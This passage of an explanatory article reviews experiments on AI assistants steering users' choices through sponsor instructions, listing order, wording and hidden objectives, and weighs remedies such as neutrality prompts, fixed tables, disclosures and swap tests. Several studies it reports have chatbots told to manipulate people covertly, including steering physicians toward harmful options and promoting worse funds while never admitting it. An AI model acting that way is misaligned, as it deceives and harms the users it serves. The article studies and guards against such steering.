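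| Make a neutral table of all the flights, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 2% | 0% | 0% |

These surviving shares assume that the models would never recommend the sponsored flight without the sponsorship request. The experiment did not test this, but it is plausible because the sponsored flight costs twice as much as a similar one. If the models would recommend it 5% of the time without the request, the share for the adviser prompt on the open-weight models would fall from 43% to 36%.

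The adviser prompt was the least dependable. It cut how often Qwen3.5-9B recommended the sponsored flight from 81% to 4%, but Gemma 4 E4B recommended it 45% of the time without the prompt and 46% with it. Maier and colleagues suggest that some models treat the new role as play-acting and keep following the system prompt. Only the prompt with the table was the best or close to it for every model. For example, GPT-4o recommended the sponsored flight 3% of the time when the customer told it to disregard sponsors and 13% with the price rule, while gpt-oss-120b did so 13% of the time when told to disregard sponsors and 0% with the price rule. Each figure for a single model comes from only 100 trials, so differences of a few points mean little.

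The starting rate is less certain than the drop. Three models classified the same unprompted answers and disagreed. GPT-4o classified 47% as sponsored recommendations, gpt-oss-120b 65% and GPT-4o mini 71%. With the added prompts, the three classifiers' average rates stayed within 4.8 points of each other. By GPT-4o mini's count, the surviving share for the adviser prompt would be about 35% at most. In an early run, the classifier used up its token limit on hidden reasoning and returned nothing, so the sponsored rate came out at 4.7%. A rate near zero can therefore result from a classifier failure even if the instruction didn't work.

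The original estimate for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 0.86, appears to be a probability, while the paper's new estimate, 0.81, is in log-odds and corresponds to a probability of 69%. The paper presents its results as a close match to the original partly because these two numbers are similar. The difference in units doesn't affect the comparison between the four prompts.

### Whether the table or the rule did the work

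The paper's title gives the table as the reason for the improvement, but the most effective prompt also told the model to pick the cheapest acceptable flight. Without a table, the price rule lowered the rate of sponsored recommendations to 2.4%, or 24 in the 1,000 trials with open-weight models, compared with 10 when the prompt also asked for a table. One small model, granite-4.0-micro, produced 14 of the 24 and 8 of the 10.

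Nobody tested a table without the rule, so the table's own effect is unknown. Comparing 24 with 10 doesn't isolate it either, because the prompt without a table also told the model not to discuss sponsorship. GPT-4o's rates were 13% and zero, and the difference may be because the table helped or because the mention of sponsorship hurt.

A table might help even without the price rule, because a recommendation for a $1,350 flight looks odd under a row listing a $650 fare. But a model could fill in the table correctly and still recommend the sponsored flight. Testing the table without the price rule would show whether the format is reliable on its own.

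The rule works well for two similar flights that differ mainly in price, but less well for the patient facing surgery. "Pick the plan with the lowest monthly payment" would remove a sponsor's influence but still lead to Alder, which costs that patient $540 more over the year. A rule leaves the model little to judge, which makes it hard for a sponsor to override but also means the model may overlook facts the user forgot to mention.

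An assistant can also favour an option without recommending it. In another task, the customer asked to book a particular flight on a non-sponsoring airline. The ten open-weight models brought up a sponsored alternative in 42% of trials. When they did, they described it more favourably than the customer's choice 52% of the time and failed to disclose the sponsorship clearly 72% of the time. Maier and colleagues tested the four prompts only on the recommendation task, so the drop to 1.0% is not evidence that a prompt would make the models describe the options evenly or disclose the sponsorship.

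### When the instruction comes from the operator

Maier and colleagues also gave GPT-4o the customer-only sentence from the original study. The rate of sponsored recommendations fell from 45% to 26%, so 58% of the original rate survived. An instruction to weigh the customer's and the company's interests equally lowered it to 35%, and with an instruction to serve only the booking site, it was 47%. When the customer asked for a table and the cheapest flight, the same model's rate had fallen to zero. Maier and colleagues conclude that a customer who adds a short request can outperform an operator who rewrites the whole system prompt.

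That conclusion goes too far, because the operator's version of the test only added one sentence to a system prompt that still contained a request to favour sponsors. An operator who wanted neutral answers would delete that request. The operator's and customer's instructions also differed in content, since the operator's was about whose interests to serve and the customer's was about which flight to pick.

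The difference may depend partly on where the instruction is placed, not only on its content. The adviser prompt contained no price rule, yet it brought GPT-4o down to 6% when placed in the customer's message. Separating the two effects would take an experiment that puts the same words in both places. Wu and colleagues deliberately phrased the sponsorship as a suggestion. A customer might find it harder to overrule an operator who ordered the model to recommend certain airlines, which would also be worth testing.

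### Leans that nobody asked for

Neutrality instructions have done much worse against position bias. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* tested the instruction "Do not be influenced by the position of the product" on shopping models, and the effect of position did not fall significantly. Telling the models to prioritize price made them respond more strongly to price, but position still influenced their choices. The researchers concluded that removing the bias requires changing the system's design as well as the prompt. *Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?* (2026) tested corrections on models that sort items into ordered categories, such as star ratings. None of them eliminated position bias, and settings that worked well in one set-up did not reliably work in another.

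Longer instructions can include steps that nobody can check. *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?* (2026) includes a system prompt that tells the model to pay equal attention to every option and to "shuffle the order mentally if needed". An operator can't see whether the model did this, whereas a program that shuffles the list leaves a record. The same prompt tells the model to treat system messages as information, not commands. That might weaken a sponsor's request, but it could equally weaken a rule the operator has good reason to set, such as one against giving medical advice.

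Buecheler and colleagues tested each pair of products in both orders, so their models' preference for the first product did not distort the average estimates. The models chose the first product in 56.3% of nearly 15,000 trials, a steering effect of 12.6 points. The figure rose to about 65% when the added sentences had little influence. Position still decided some individual choices, and testing both orders would not have protected a shopper who got only one of those answers.

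Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025), in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, tested an adjective instruction more directly. They told GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash either their own identity or a rival's, then asked for advice on business decisions. In one case, an executive asked for help evaluating a job candidate who had praised one AI model and dismissed another. The other cases concerned security software and a medical chatbot, each powered by one of the models.

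The models tended to give higher ratings to whatever was linked to the identity they had been given. A rating drawn at random from the favoured side beat one from the other side 65.6% of the time, where 50% would mean no preference. When the researchers repeated six of the twelve versions with an instruction to be "neutral and unbiased", the figure was 64.9%. About 96% of the preference therefore remained (14.9 of 15.6 points above 50%), but this is a rough estimate because the first figure covers all twelve versions and the second only six. In the more reliable comparison of each version with and without the instruction, the bias was unchanged in five of the six and slightly smaller in the sixth.

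Removing the line that told the model its identity worked far better than asking the model to ignore it. In a word-pairing task, GPT-4o linked its own name with positive words about half the time when the prompt didn't state its identity. When the prompt included "You are ChatGPT", it did so more than 90% of the time, and asking it to be neutral reduced this only slightly. Both models are now old, and the differences in ratings were often less than a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale. Operators whose assistants compare their maker's products with a rival's should still test the comparison with and without the identity line.

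Other adjective instructions have a similarly weak record. The "unbiased summarizer" prompt described earlier helped one model on product reviews and hurt another, and *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* (2026) describes a "neutrality gap" in models that simulate users. One plausible reason, though the data don't establish it, is that an adjective gives the model nothing to check its answer against.

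### Changing the numbers instead of asking the model to see past them

*Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) compared instructing a model with changing the text it reads. The researchers wrote 240 scenarios about health, money, careers and legal rights, each with a question about whether someone should take a particular action. One version gave the chance of success, such as 80%, and another gave the equivalent chance of not succeeding, 20%. Seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, answered "yes", "no" or "uncertain".

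The answer differed between the success and failure wordings in 32.4% of cases. This rate ranged from 22% for Qwen3-VL-235B to 63% for GPT-4o mini. The answer flipped between "yes" and "no" in only 0.6% of cases. Most changes were from "yes" to "uncertain" or from "uncertain" to "no" as the wording moved from success to failure, so the failure wording made the advice more discouraging.

The researchers then tested two remedies on GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, using 32 of the scenarios rewritten in a conversational style. The first told the models to identify both probabilities and base their advice on them. The second, which the paper calls canonicalization, stated both probabilities in the same form in every prompt. The last column shows how much riskier the models rated an action, on a five-point scale, after the negative wording.

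| What the model received | Different advice | Rise in risk rating |
|---|---|---|
| One probability | 34.2% | 0.363 |
| One probability and the instruction | 22.8% | 0.154 |
| Both probabilities | 6.7% | −0.010 |

Some of this disagreement is random, since the advice differed 7.1% of the time when the researchers repeated an identical prompt. Stating both probabilities reduced the disagreement to about that level. Subtracting 7.1 points from the other two figures leaves 27.1 points of disagreement without the instruction and 15.7 with it, so 58% of the effect survives. On the risk ratings, which also record the direction of the change, 42% survives. Roughly half of the effect therefore survived an instruction much more specific than "be neutral".

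Models predictably give the same advice when the two prompts contain the same numbers in the same form. The method works because the model no longer has to detect slanted wording and correct for it. This supports the earlier advice to have a program convert insurers' figures to a common form.

Consistent advice can still be bad, as Zhang and colleagues point out, because a model could be wrong in the same way every time. The study also measured only what models advised, so it doesn't show whether people who read both probabilities would choose more consistently.

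### Answers that people rate as neutral

Andrew Hall and Justin Grimmer of Stanford and Sean Westwood of Dartmouth collected answers from 24 models to 30 political questions and showed them to more than 10,000 Americans. Harrison's *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (2025) reports that people saw nearly all the models as left-leaning on 18 of the questions. When the researchers prompted the models to be neutral, people found the answers less biased, thought they were better and trusted them more. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) adds that the drop in perceived slant was largest among Republicans.

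These are ratings, and nobody in the study had to choose an option after reading an answer. In both the e-book experiment and the coffee and hotel experiment, people's opinions of an answer poorly predicted how it affected their choices.

The neutral answers also contained more words such as "balance", "complex" and "careful". Phrases like these can make an answer sound even-handed while the order, the space and the choice of facts stay the same:

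> Choosing a plan takes careful thought, and each one has its strengths. Birch costs $390 a month, its $1,500 deductible limits your bills if you need surgery, and nine in ten local doctors accept it. Alder costs $310 and Cedar costs $470.

A reader might well rate this as balanced because of its first sentence, even though nearly all the detail is about Birch. The raters in the political study also compared answers side by side, which probably made a slant easier to spot than it would be for a user who sees only one answer.

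If people discount only the slant they expect, as Conlon and Schwardmann suggest, an instruction that merely makes an answer sound balanced could increase how much it steers them. This is an inference, and testing it would require an experiment that records people's choices. Every surviving share given above comes from models' recommendations or ratings, and none of these studies measured one for people.

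Hall, who helped run the political study, is cautious about neutrality as a goal. Harrison quotes him calling it "not a panacea", because an answer can seem neutral and be wrong, and because a neutral stance can reinforce the status quo. In *Don't Let AI Choose Your Politics For You*, he writes that supporters of both parties liked neutral answers best, but that people's considered judgements may differ from how they respond to an assistant that tells them what they want to hear. He proposes that an assistant offer a menu of clearly labelled viewpoints, so that users who want a slant can choose it openly. In a product comparison, the assistant could similarly offer to rank the plans by price, deductible or choice of doctors.

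### Writing the instruction

An instruction has a better chance of working if it replaces the adjective with things that a program or a judge can check. For the three health plans, an operator might write:

> Compare the plans in one table, in the order supplied. For each plan, give the monthly price, the deductible, and how many local doctors in 100 accept it and how many do not. Do not call any plan popular, standard or best. If the user has stated a criterion, say which plan meets it best and why. If not, ask what matters most to them.

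"In the order supplied" lets a program set the order. The fixed attributes prevent the model from giving Birch's deductible and leaving out Cedar's. The last two sentences allow a recommendation when the user has given a basis for one, so the instruction doesn't force the assistant to withhold something as useful as the $540. The operator should also delete any line that favours a particular insurer, because the flight studies show that adding a sentence that contradicts the line may not cancel its effect.

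This combination is a reasonable guess based on separate findings, and it needs its own test. The table below applies the same evidence to each channel. "Measured" marks results from the studies described here, "inferred" marks what seems likely from those results, and "untested" means that none of the studies tested a neutrality instruction on that channel. For instance, Pilli and Nallur found that calling an option the current one moves people's choices, but they did not test whether an instruction would stop a chatbot from using that label.

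| Channel | What an instruction can remove | What it cannot remove | Evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order | Inferred: the model's freedom to choose the order, if a rule or a program sets it | Every list has a first option. Measured: "ignore position" did not significantly reduce position bias | *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* | Moderate for models; untested for people |
| Default-like marking | Measured: nearly all recommendations of a sponsored flight, with a price rule. Inferred: labels such as "most popular" | A default that exists outside the answer, such as automatic renewal | Maier and colleagues; mixed results for a vaguer instruction in Wu and colleagues | Strong for one flight task with models; untested for labels and closing lines |
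| Attribute wording | Measured: about half of the effect of positive or negative wording on models' advice, or nearly all of it if the input states both probabilities | One figure still comes first, and someone has to choose the attributes | Zhang and colleagues | Moderate for models; untested for people |
| Space | Inferred: missing facts, if every plan has the same rows | Real differences that take more words to explain | Indirect: in the e-book experiment, an instruction to promote subtly cut the extra words per sponsored book from 67 to 29 | Untested |
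| Tone | Inferred: superlatives and one-sided caveats, if the instruction names them | The associations of ordinary words such as "deductible" | Ratings only: people saw neutrally prompted answers as less biased, as Harrison reports | Untested for choices |

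## Warning users that an answer may steer them

An operator could leave the order and wording of an answer unchanged and add a line such as "This answer may favour some plans over others". Users would then have to correct for the slant themselves. The experiments closest to this idea give little reason to expect it to work, although a label is easy to add and seems attractive for biases that instructions fail to remove.

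### What a warning asks of the user

A warning protects users only if they notice the slant, connect it to particular wording and correct for it by the right amount. If half of the users who reach each step succeed at it, the warning protects one user in eight.

Even experts can fail to notice that an AI model is steering them. In *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence* (2026), Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues had 225 physicians make decisions about real, anonymised cases with help from an AI model. For part of the experiment, the researchers secretly told the model to steer the physicians towards harmful options. With this steering, 49% of decisions were harmful, compared with 2% when the model promoted correct options. Of the 190 physicians who made at least one harmful decision while being steered this way, 141 reported nothing unusual about the model.

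Few physicians noticed anything odd, and only two suspected systematic steering. Steering can leave only faint clues in the text. A ProMarket article describes an analysis in which shopping assistants told to steer users wrote in only slightly more positive and emotional language.

To correct by the right amount, users need to know how large the effect is. Suppose 100 users would split evenly between two plans, Alder and Birch, but listing Birch first raises its share to 56. A warning that moves six of those 56 back to Alder cancels the effect. If the warning instead moves 15 away from Birch, only 41 choose it, and the answer now steers people towards Alder. An individual user can't tell whether they are one of the six whose choice the order changed.

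### Disclosing an interest in a choice of funds

Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, tested a disclosure using a choice that had a right answer. Of the 3,700 people in the final sample, 2,300 acted as investors. In each of six periods, each investor had 100 units of experimental money and decided how much to put into an index fund. They then picked one of two providers whose funds tracked the same invented index. Provider A took 2 units from each contribution and 9% of the final pot, while Provider B took 6 units from each contribution and 3% of the final pot.

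If someone contributes *x* each period, the final pot after fees is proportional to:

(*x* − commission) × (1 − final fee)

Someone contributing 50 gets 48 × 0.91 = 43.68 with A and 44 × 0.97 = 42.68 with B, so A is better. Someone contributing 100 gets 89.18 with A and 91.18 with B, so B is better. The two funds are equal at a contribution of about 66.7. The index multiplies both results by the same number, so the better fund stays better whatever the market does.

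Among the 300 investors who got no advice, 63.7% chose the better fund. The others consulted an adviser that promoted one fund, picked at random. The table shows how many chose the better fund.

| Adviser | Investors | Adviser promoted the better fund | Adviser promoted the worse fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot with a neutral label | 600 | 87.2% | 34.4% |
| Chatbot from the investor's bank, with disclosure | 600 | 90.0% | 35.2% |
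| Another participant, paid by commission | 600 | 80.1% | 48.8% |
| Professional financial adviser, paid by commission | 200 | 82.2% | 38.4% |

Both chatbots ran on GPT-5 mini with instructions to promote a fund, so "neutral" describes only the label. Evidence Investor's *When AI financial advice misleads by design* (2026) reports that they were told to steer users subtly and never admit to being committed to one provider. When the researchers simply asked the model which fund was better, it answered correctly in 99% of 1,000 tests.

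In the bank version, the researchers told investors that their choice would affect the bonus of another participant, who was playing the bank. When the chatbot promoted the worse fund, this disclosure raised correct choices by an estimated 0.8 points (95% interval about −7 to 9). The chatbot had lowered correct choices by 29 points, so the best estimate is that the disclosure reversed almost none of that drop, though it could plausibly have reversed up to about a third. The "Sponsored" labels in the e-book experiment had no significant effect on choices either.

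However, the disclosure was vague. Investors knew that someone had an interest, but not which fund earned the bonus or how large it was, so they did not know which way to correct. The chatbot also changed from an unnamed adviser to the bank's own, which may have led some people to trust it more and could have hidden a small benefit from the disclosure. A more specific line, such as "We earn more if you choose Provider A", might work better, but this experiment didn't test one.

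Investors who knew about the conflict of interest also followed human advisers, though less often than they followed the chatbots. They followed the professionals at a rate closer to that for the chatbots, but the comparison is imprecise because there were only about 100 investors for each direction of advice.

Skill at the task gave investors little protection. Of those who had contributed at least 67 units, 87.7% chose correctly without advice, but only 48% did when either chatbot promoted the worse fund. Some of the correct choices made without advice were probably luck, because Provider B was right for this group and 72% of the people for whom B was wrong chose it too. Many investors may simply have picked the lower percentage fee.

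### When a warning discounts good advice

A general warning can also make people ignore advice that would have helped them. Suppose a warning led half of the investors to ignore the neutrally labelled chatbot and choose as well as people without advice. Correct choices would rise from 34% to 49% when the chatbot promoted the worse fund, but fall from 87% to 75% when it promoted the better one. On these figures, the warning would do more good than harm only if the chatbot promoted the worse fund more than about 45% of the time.

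There is some evidence that labels can make people less likely to favor useful advice. In *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, people preferred the AI's advice to a human's in 53.7% of dilemmas when they didn't know its source, and in 47% when they did. The advice was the same in both cases, and people had found it highly useful.

A warning may also fail to reduce an answer's influence. Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions* describes experiments in which more than 2,500 people used a writing tool with biased suggestions. Their opinions on issues such as the death penalty moved towards the tool's bias, whether researchers warned them beforehand, debriefed them afterwards or did neither. People partly persuade themselves when they write an essay, so writing one may influence them more than reading one. The result may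 therefore not fully apply to product comparisons, which users only read.

### Chatbots with a hidden objective

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025), Sabour, Liu and colleagues at the University of Hong Kong and Tsinghua University studied longer conversations in which participants received no warning. They gave 233 people three scenarios each, either about purchases, such as a fitness tracker, or about emotional problems, such as a fight with a friend. Every scenario had four options in random order. One was designed to be best, and the others had flaws, such as a subscription that would exceed the budget. Participants rated the options on ten-point scales, exchanged at least ten turns with a chatbot built on GPT-4o, and rated them again.

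One version of the chatbot was meant to help the user. Another had a hidden objective that awarded it 100 points for moving the user to a particular bad option, 50 for either of the other bad options and none for the best one. A third had the same objective and a list of psychological tactics. All three had the user's scores on a short personality test.

Compared with the helpful version, the chatbot with a hidden objective made the odds that someone rated the promoted option above the best one 5.2 times as high for purchases and 5.5 times as high for emotional problems. With the tactics, the odds were 8.0 and 5.7 times as high, but there was no clear evidence that the tactics made the chatbot more effective overall. Users whose warning teaches them to look for well-known tricks could therefore miss most of the influence.

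The study has since appeared in *PNAS*. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) reports that the largest shifts in the published version were 38 percentage points for purchases and 20 for emotional problems. For purchases, 87% of participants said the chatbot with only a hidden objective was helpful, compared with 97.5% for the version that tried to help. A few participants mentioned possible ulterior motives without being asked. The scenarios were hypothetical and nobody spent money, so the shifts in real purchases could be smaller.

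### Advice or a prompt to reflect

An assistant could also help users correct for steering from elsewhere, such as a seller's page. The Behavioural Insights Team, which began as a nudge unit in the British government, tested this in *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025). It gave 3,793 adults in Britain and the United States a series of decisions designed to produce well-known biases. One group had no assistant, and another could choose whether to open one. A third, the "Shown" group, had to send the assistant at least one message before answering. A "Reflective" group had to do the same, but instead of giving answers, their assistant asked questions and could name common decision traps.

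One decision tested the decoy effect, in which adding an option clearly worse than one of the others makes that other option look more attractive. People chose between an online magazine subscription for $59 and a print and online subscription for $125. Half of them also saw a decoy, print alone for $125. The decoy lowered the share who chose the $59 subscription by 10 percentage points among people without an assistant and by 30 percentage points in the Shown group.

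BIT isn't sure why, but its trials of the assistant suggest a reason. Without the decoy, the assistant sometimes warned that the expensive subscription was there to distort people's judgement, and this warning favoured the cheap one. With the decoy, it correctly explained that the print-only option pushes people towards the $125 bundle, but then recommended the bundle anyway as the most logical choice.

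The Shown assistant did reduce the other biases. For instance, people were more likely to keep a hotel meeting room after paying $300 for it than after paying a $30 deposit, even though a better room was now free. This gap was 29 points without an assistant and 16 with the Shown assistant, which had a clear argument to give, that the money was gone either way.

Encouraging reflection helped much less. The Reflective assistant did not significantly reduce any of the four biases, and the estimated decoy effect with it was about 17 points, larger than with no assistant. When BIT later removed the assistants and gave everyone a similar pair of problems, the groups did not differ significantly, so practice with an assistant apparently had no lasting effect.

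All these comparisons are uncertain because the groups had different dropout rates. About 94% of those without an assistant finished, compared with 70% of the Shown group and 65% of the Reflective group. Under worst-case assumptions about who left, several of the effects could shrink a lot or reverse.

### Leanings that nobody intended

The Bayreuth, HKU and physician experiments all used models instructed to promote something. Such a model can combine the order of options with praise, omissions and replies to objections, so the results are weak evidence about an assistant that happens to list Birch first. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Cheung, 2026), participants discussed a donation with a chatbot, another person or nobody. They found the chatbot more convincing than the human adviser, but donations did not differ between the groups. That comparison could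 still miss advice that led some people to give more and others less.

Unintended leanings can still influence people. *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study in which accurate chatbot summaries, written in reply to neutral questions, subtly shifted readers' opinions. In the HKU experiment, some people moved towards worse options even after talking to the helpful version. Sabour and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o's own biases may explain this, though some ratings would probably change after any ten-turn conversation.

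Disclosure works poorly in these cases because there is no sponsor to name. The operator may not know which option the answer favours, and users can't correct for a bias if the warning is only a line such as "AI answers can be biased". An operator who does know which option is favoured can usually fix the answer, which also protects users who never read warnings.

Greubel and colleagues propose a remedy of this kind for financial advice. They say a firm's assistant should not recommend a product that leaves the customer worse off than an equivalent one in every outcome, unless the firm records a reason specific to that customer. Operators should still disclose commissions, since some users will want a different adviser and regulators need to know whom to check. But the disclosure should accompany a fair comparison, and the evidence doesn't support using it instead of one.

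### What a user can do alone

A user who suspects a slant can ask the assistant to present the options differently. None of these experiments tested whether such requests change people's choices, and users may rarely make them. The Bayreuth investors could send up to ten messages, but most often sent just one.

The easiest way to check whether order affected a recommendation is to reverse the options and ask again. If the assistant recommends Alder when Alder comes first and Birch when Birch does, its recommendation deserves little weight. The check works best in a new conversation, because a model that has its earlier answer in view may repeat it. A single change could also be chance, so trying each order more than once helps. This check can't expose a sponsor's influence, since a model instructed to promote Birch will probably do so in either order.

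Asking for the case against the first option, Alder, can reveal drawbacks that the answer omitted. But asking only about Alder creates a new slant, because the user then sees no faults listed for Birch. "Give the two strongest reasons against each plan" avoids this. The user still depends on the assistant to choose serious objections, and an assistant that is promoting Birch could offer trivial objections to it.

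A fixed table is the most useful of these requests because it limits wording, space and omissions together, and the user can check its figures against the source. In the flight tests, a request for a table and the cheapest acceptable flight nearly eliminated sponsored recommendations. The choice of rows matters, though. The Bayreuth investors already had both providers' fees, and the fees alone look like a trade-off. For someone contributing 50 units, the last row of this table settles the question:

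| | Provider A | Provider B |
|---|---|---|
| Commission on each contribution | 2 | 6 |
| Fee on the final pot | 9% | 3% |
| Left from each 50 after fees, before growth | 43.68 | 42.68 |

The user should therefore name the rows they want in the table, including the result they care about. For the health plans, they could write: "Make one table with the monthly price, the deductible and my total cost for the year with $600 of medical bills and with $10,000." If the choice is expensive, they should check the prices and deductibles on the insurers' own pages, because a neat table can contain wrong numbers.

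## Testing whether an answer still steers

Asking again with the options reversed shows how an assistant behaves, but not whether its answer changed the user's choice, because a user who has read one version will read the second with the first in mind. An operator can measure the effect on users with a swap test, which gives each version of the answer to different people and compares their choices. Counting words or caveats can't show how much an answer steers people.

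### Running the test with people

Suppose an operator wants to know whether listing Alder first makes more users choose it.

1. Fix the options and the facts. Both versions must give the same prices, deductibles and doctor figures, or a difference in choices could come from the facts.
2. Write two versions that differ in one channel. Here, one version lists Alder first and the other lists Birch first, in otherwise identical sentences.
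3. Assign each person to a version at random. If the operator showed one version in May and the other in June, a price rise in the news could explain the difference.
4. Record which plan each person chooses, with something real at stake if possible.
5. Subtract one version's share from the other's.

The operator should also count the people who leave before choosing. If one version makes more people leave, those who remain may differ between the groups.

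Testing an assistant that writes a new answer each time also requires generating a separate answer for each person. If everyone in a group reads the same answer, an accidental phrase in it could cause the difference between groups. Such accidents average out over many answers.

Say that 200 people see each version, and 58% choose Alder when it comes first and 47% when it comes second. The steering effect is 11 points. Its standard error, which measures how much the result would vary by chance between repeats of the test, is:

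√[(0.58 × 0.42 + 0.47 × 0.53) / 200] = 0.0496, or about 5 points

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, from about 1 to 21 points. Order probably matters, but the effect could be anywhere from trivial to very large.

To plan a test, an operator needs to decide which size of effect it should be able to detect. The number of people per version is roughly:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2p(1 − p) / d²

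Here *p* is the share of people choosing the option, and *d* is the steering effect as a proportion. The 1.96 corresponds to a 95% interval, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size *d* (its power). Halving the effect quadruples the number of people needed. When shares are near one half, detecting an effect of 10 percentage points takes about 390 people per version, compared with about 1,570 for 5 points and about 9,800 for 2 points.

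A small test that finds no significant effect is poor evidence of neutrality. With 200 people per version, a true effect of 5 points would fail to reach significance about five times in six.

### Why "it's your decision" proves nothing

Assistants often end a comparison with "it's your decision" or "both are good choices". These phrases don't show whether the rest of the answer steers the user. If both versions above ended with "it's your decision" and Alder's share still differed by 11 points, the steering effect would still be 11 points.

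The phrase might even make people more compliant. Psychologists have studied "but you are free to accept or refuse" as a way to get people to agree to requests, such as giving a stranger change for the bus. *The Effectiveness of the "But-you-are-free" technique* (Fillon, Souchet and colleagues, 2023) pooled 52 experiments with 19,528 people and found that it increased compliance by g = 0.44 (a measure very similar to Cohen's d). But the seven studies with a low risk of bias averaged only 0.11, with an interval from −0.18 to 0.40, so the phrase may do nothing. Neither estimate gives an operator a reason to rely on the phrase as protection against steering.

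An assistant can influence people even when it doesn't recommend anything. Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, asked 200 American adults to write advice for people facing real dilemmas. Some first talked to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which had been prompted not to recommend an action, argue for any values or settle the dilemma. The rest read a fixed set of AI-written considerations. Afterwards, those who had chatted gave more weight to personal values, particularly personal success, relative to social ones. The difference was 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations, depending on the model. It had nearly disappeared by the next task, and people's opinions of the assistant did not predict who had shifted. The experiment measured values, not choices between options, so it doesn't show that anyone's decision changed.

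### Testing several channels at once

An operator could test order, wording and a neutrality instruction in one experiment instead of three by using a *factorial design*, which includes every combination of them. With two settings for each, that makes eight versions, and everyone in the experiment contributes to the estimate of each effect.

When the operator tests an instruction, the assistant has to write the answers itself, because an instruction can't affect text that is already written. Instead of varying the answers, the operator can vary the web page that the assistant reads. The page lists either Alder or Birch first, and it uses the favourable figure to describe either Alder's or Birch's doctors. The results in the table are invented.

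| Listed first on the page | Described favourably on the page | Chose Birch, no instruction | Chose Birch, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birch | Birch | 58% | 55% |
| Birch | Alder | 50% | 53% |
| Alder | Birch | 50% | 47% |
| Alder | Alder | 42% | 45% |

Without the instruction, Birch averages 54% when the page lists it first and 46% when it doesn't, so the order effect is 8 points. The wording effect is also 8 points. With the instruction, the order effect is still 8 points, but the wording effect falls to 2 (51% against 49%), so the surviving share is 100% for order and 25% for wording. Testing the two channels only in combination would not have shown that the instruction left the order effect unchanged.

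With 400 people in each of the eight versions, or 3,200 in total, each 8-point effect has a margin of error of about 5 points. The fall in the wording effect from 8 points to 2 has a larger margin, about 7 points, because it is a difference between two differences, so the instruction might have had no effect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 6-point fall, the test would need about 8,700 people in total.

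The investment experiment by Rahman and colleagues varied an assistant's style and its use of personal facts in a factorial design with four groups of 60. The researchers kept the evidence and the order of arguments the same in every group, and balanced the rankings that the AI argued for within each group so that a company's popularity could not be mistaken for the effect of a persuasive style. Each main comparison was between 120 people and 120 others, which gives an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 18 points. The design could therefore detect the 24-point effect of personal arguments on whether people changed their ranking, but it could easily have missed a real effect of style.

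### A shopping assistant that pushed in both directions

In January 2024, Werner, Soraperra and colleagues ran an early experiment of this kind with a chatbot, reported in *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (2024). They asked 528 people in Britain to choose between two Haruki Murakami novels with similar prices and ratings, *Norwegian Wood* and *Kafka on the Shore*. Participants had ten minutes to talk to an assistant built on GPT-4 and could win a bonus for answering questions about the books afterwards.

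The assistant had instructions to favour one book subtly, stressing its strengths and playing down its weaknesses without lying. Half the design favoured one title and half favoured the other, with otherwise identical instructions. Swapping the favourite changed the books' shares by 36 points, with a margin of error of roughly 8 points if the groups were about the same size.

Werner and colleagues describe this as 36% of consumers switching. It is a net figure, so more than 36% may have changed their choice in either direction. It also reflects the combined effect of everything the assistant did, so the experiment can't show how much it mattered that, for instance, the assistant named the favoured book about 15 times per conversation and the other about 9 times.

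About 39% of participants did not notice that the assistant was trying to influence them, even though the instructions had told everyone that it served a seller who preferred to sell some books over others. The assistant still had a significant effect on those who noticed, nearly all of whom could name the book it favoured. The effect looked larger among those who hadn't noticed, but that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.09). Participants weren't assigned to the two groups, so the groups may also have differed in other ways, such as how much people cared which book they got.

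The experiment had no unsteered group. Without one, an operator can't tell whether an assistant is pushing hard for one plan and hardly at all for the other. The researchers argue that omitting this group loses nothing because a neutral result would always fall in the middle, but it may lie between the two steered results without being halfway. In the organ donor experiment, the result with no default was close to the result under one default and far from the result under the other.

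Later experiments added a neutral comparison. Greubel and colleagues included investors without advice in the index fund study, so they could measure each direction separately. Advice shifted choices by 23.6 points towards the better fund and 29.3 towards the worse one. The difference between the two directions was therefore 53 points, compared with 36 in the 2024 experiment with novels. In the e-book experiment, Salvi and colleagues found a 34-point difference between promotion and mere placement. That is comparable to the effect of a push in one direction in the 2024 experiment, which would be about 18 points if the neutral share were halfway. The later effects are larger, but the tasks differed too much to show that the models had become more persuasive.

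Researchers can also compare each person with themselves. Conlon and Schwardmann gave every participant some tasks without a chatbot, some with an ordinary one and some with a more sycophantic one. The two chatbots differed only in their system prompt, and the researchers separately randomised whether they ran on GPT-5.2 or GPT-4o. An operator could do the same with different sets of plans. This design needs fewer people because differences between individuals largely cancel out.

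The largest of these experiments shows why checking an answer's text is a poor substitute for measuring people's choices. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. When the researchers told the model to use manipulative cues, such as appeals to guilt or fear, 30.3% of its replies in conversations about public policy contained one, compared with 8.8% when they gave it a goal but no such instruction. Yet the two versions did not differ significantly in how far they changed people's beliefs or actions. Results in India differed from those in the other two countries in 22 of 24 comparisons, so an operator should test the assistant on the people who will use it.

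### Testing the model without people

Tests on a model alone are cheaper, and they can show which plan it recommends before any user sees an answer.

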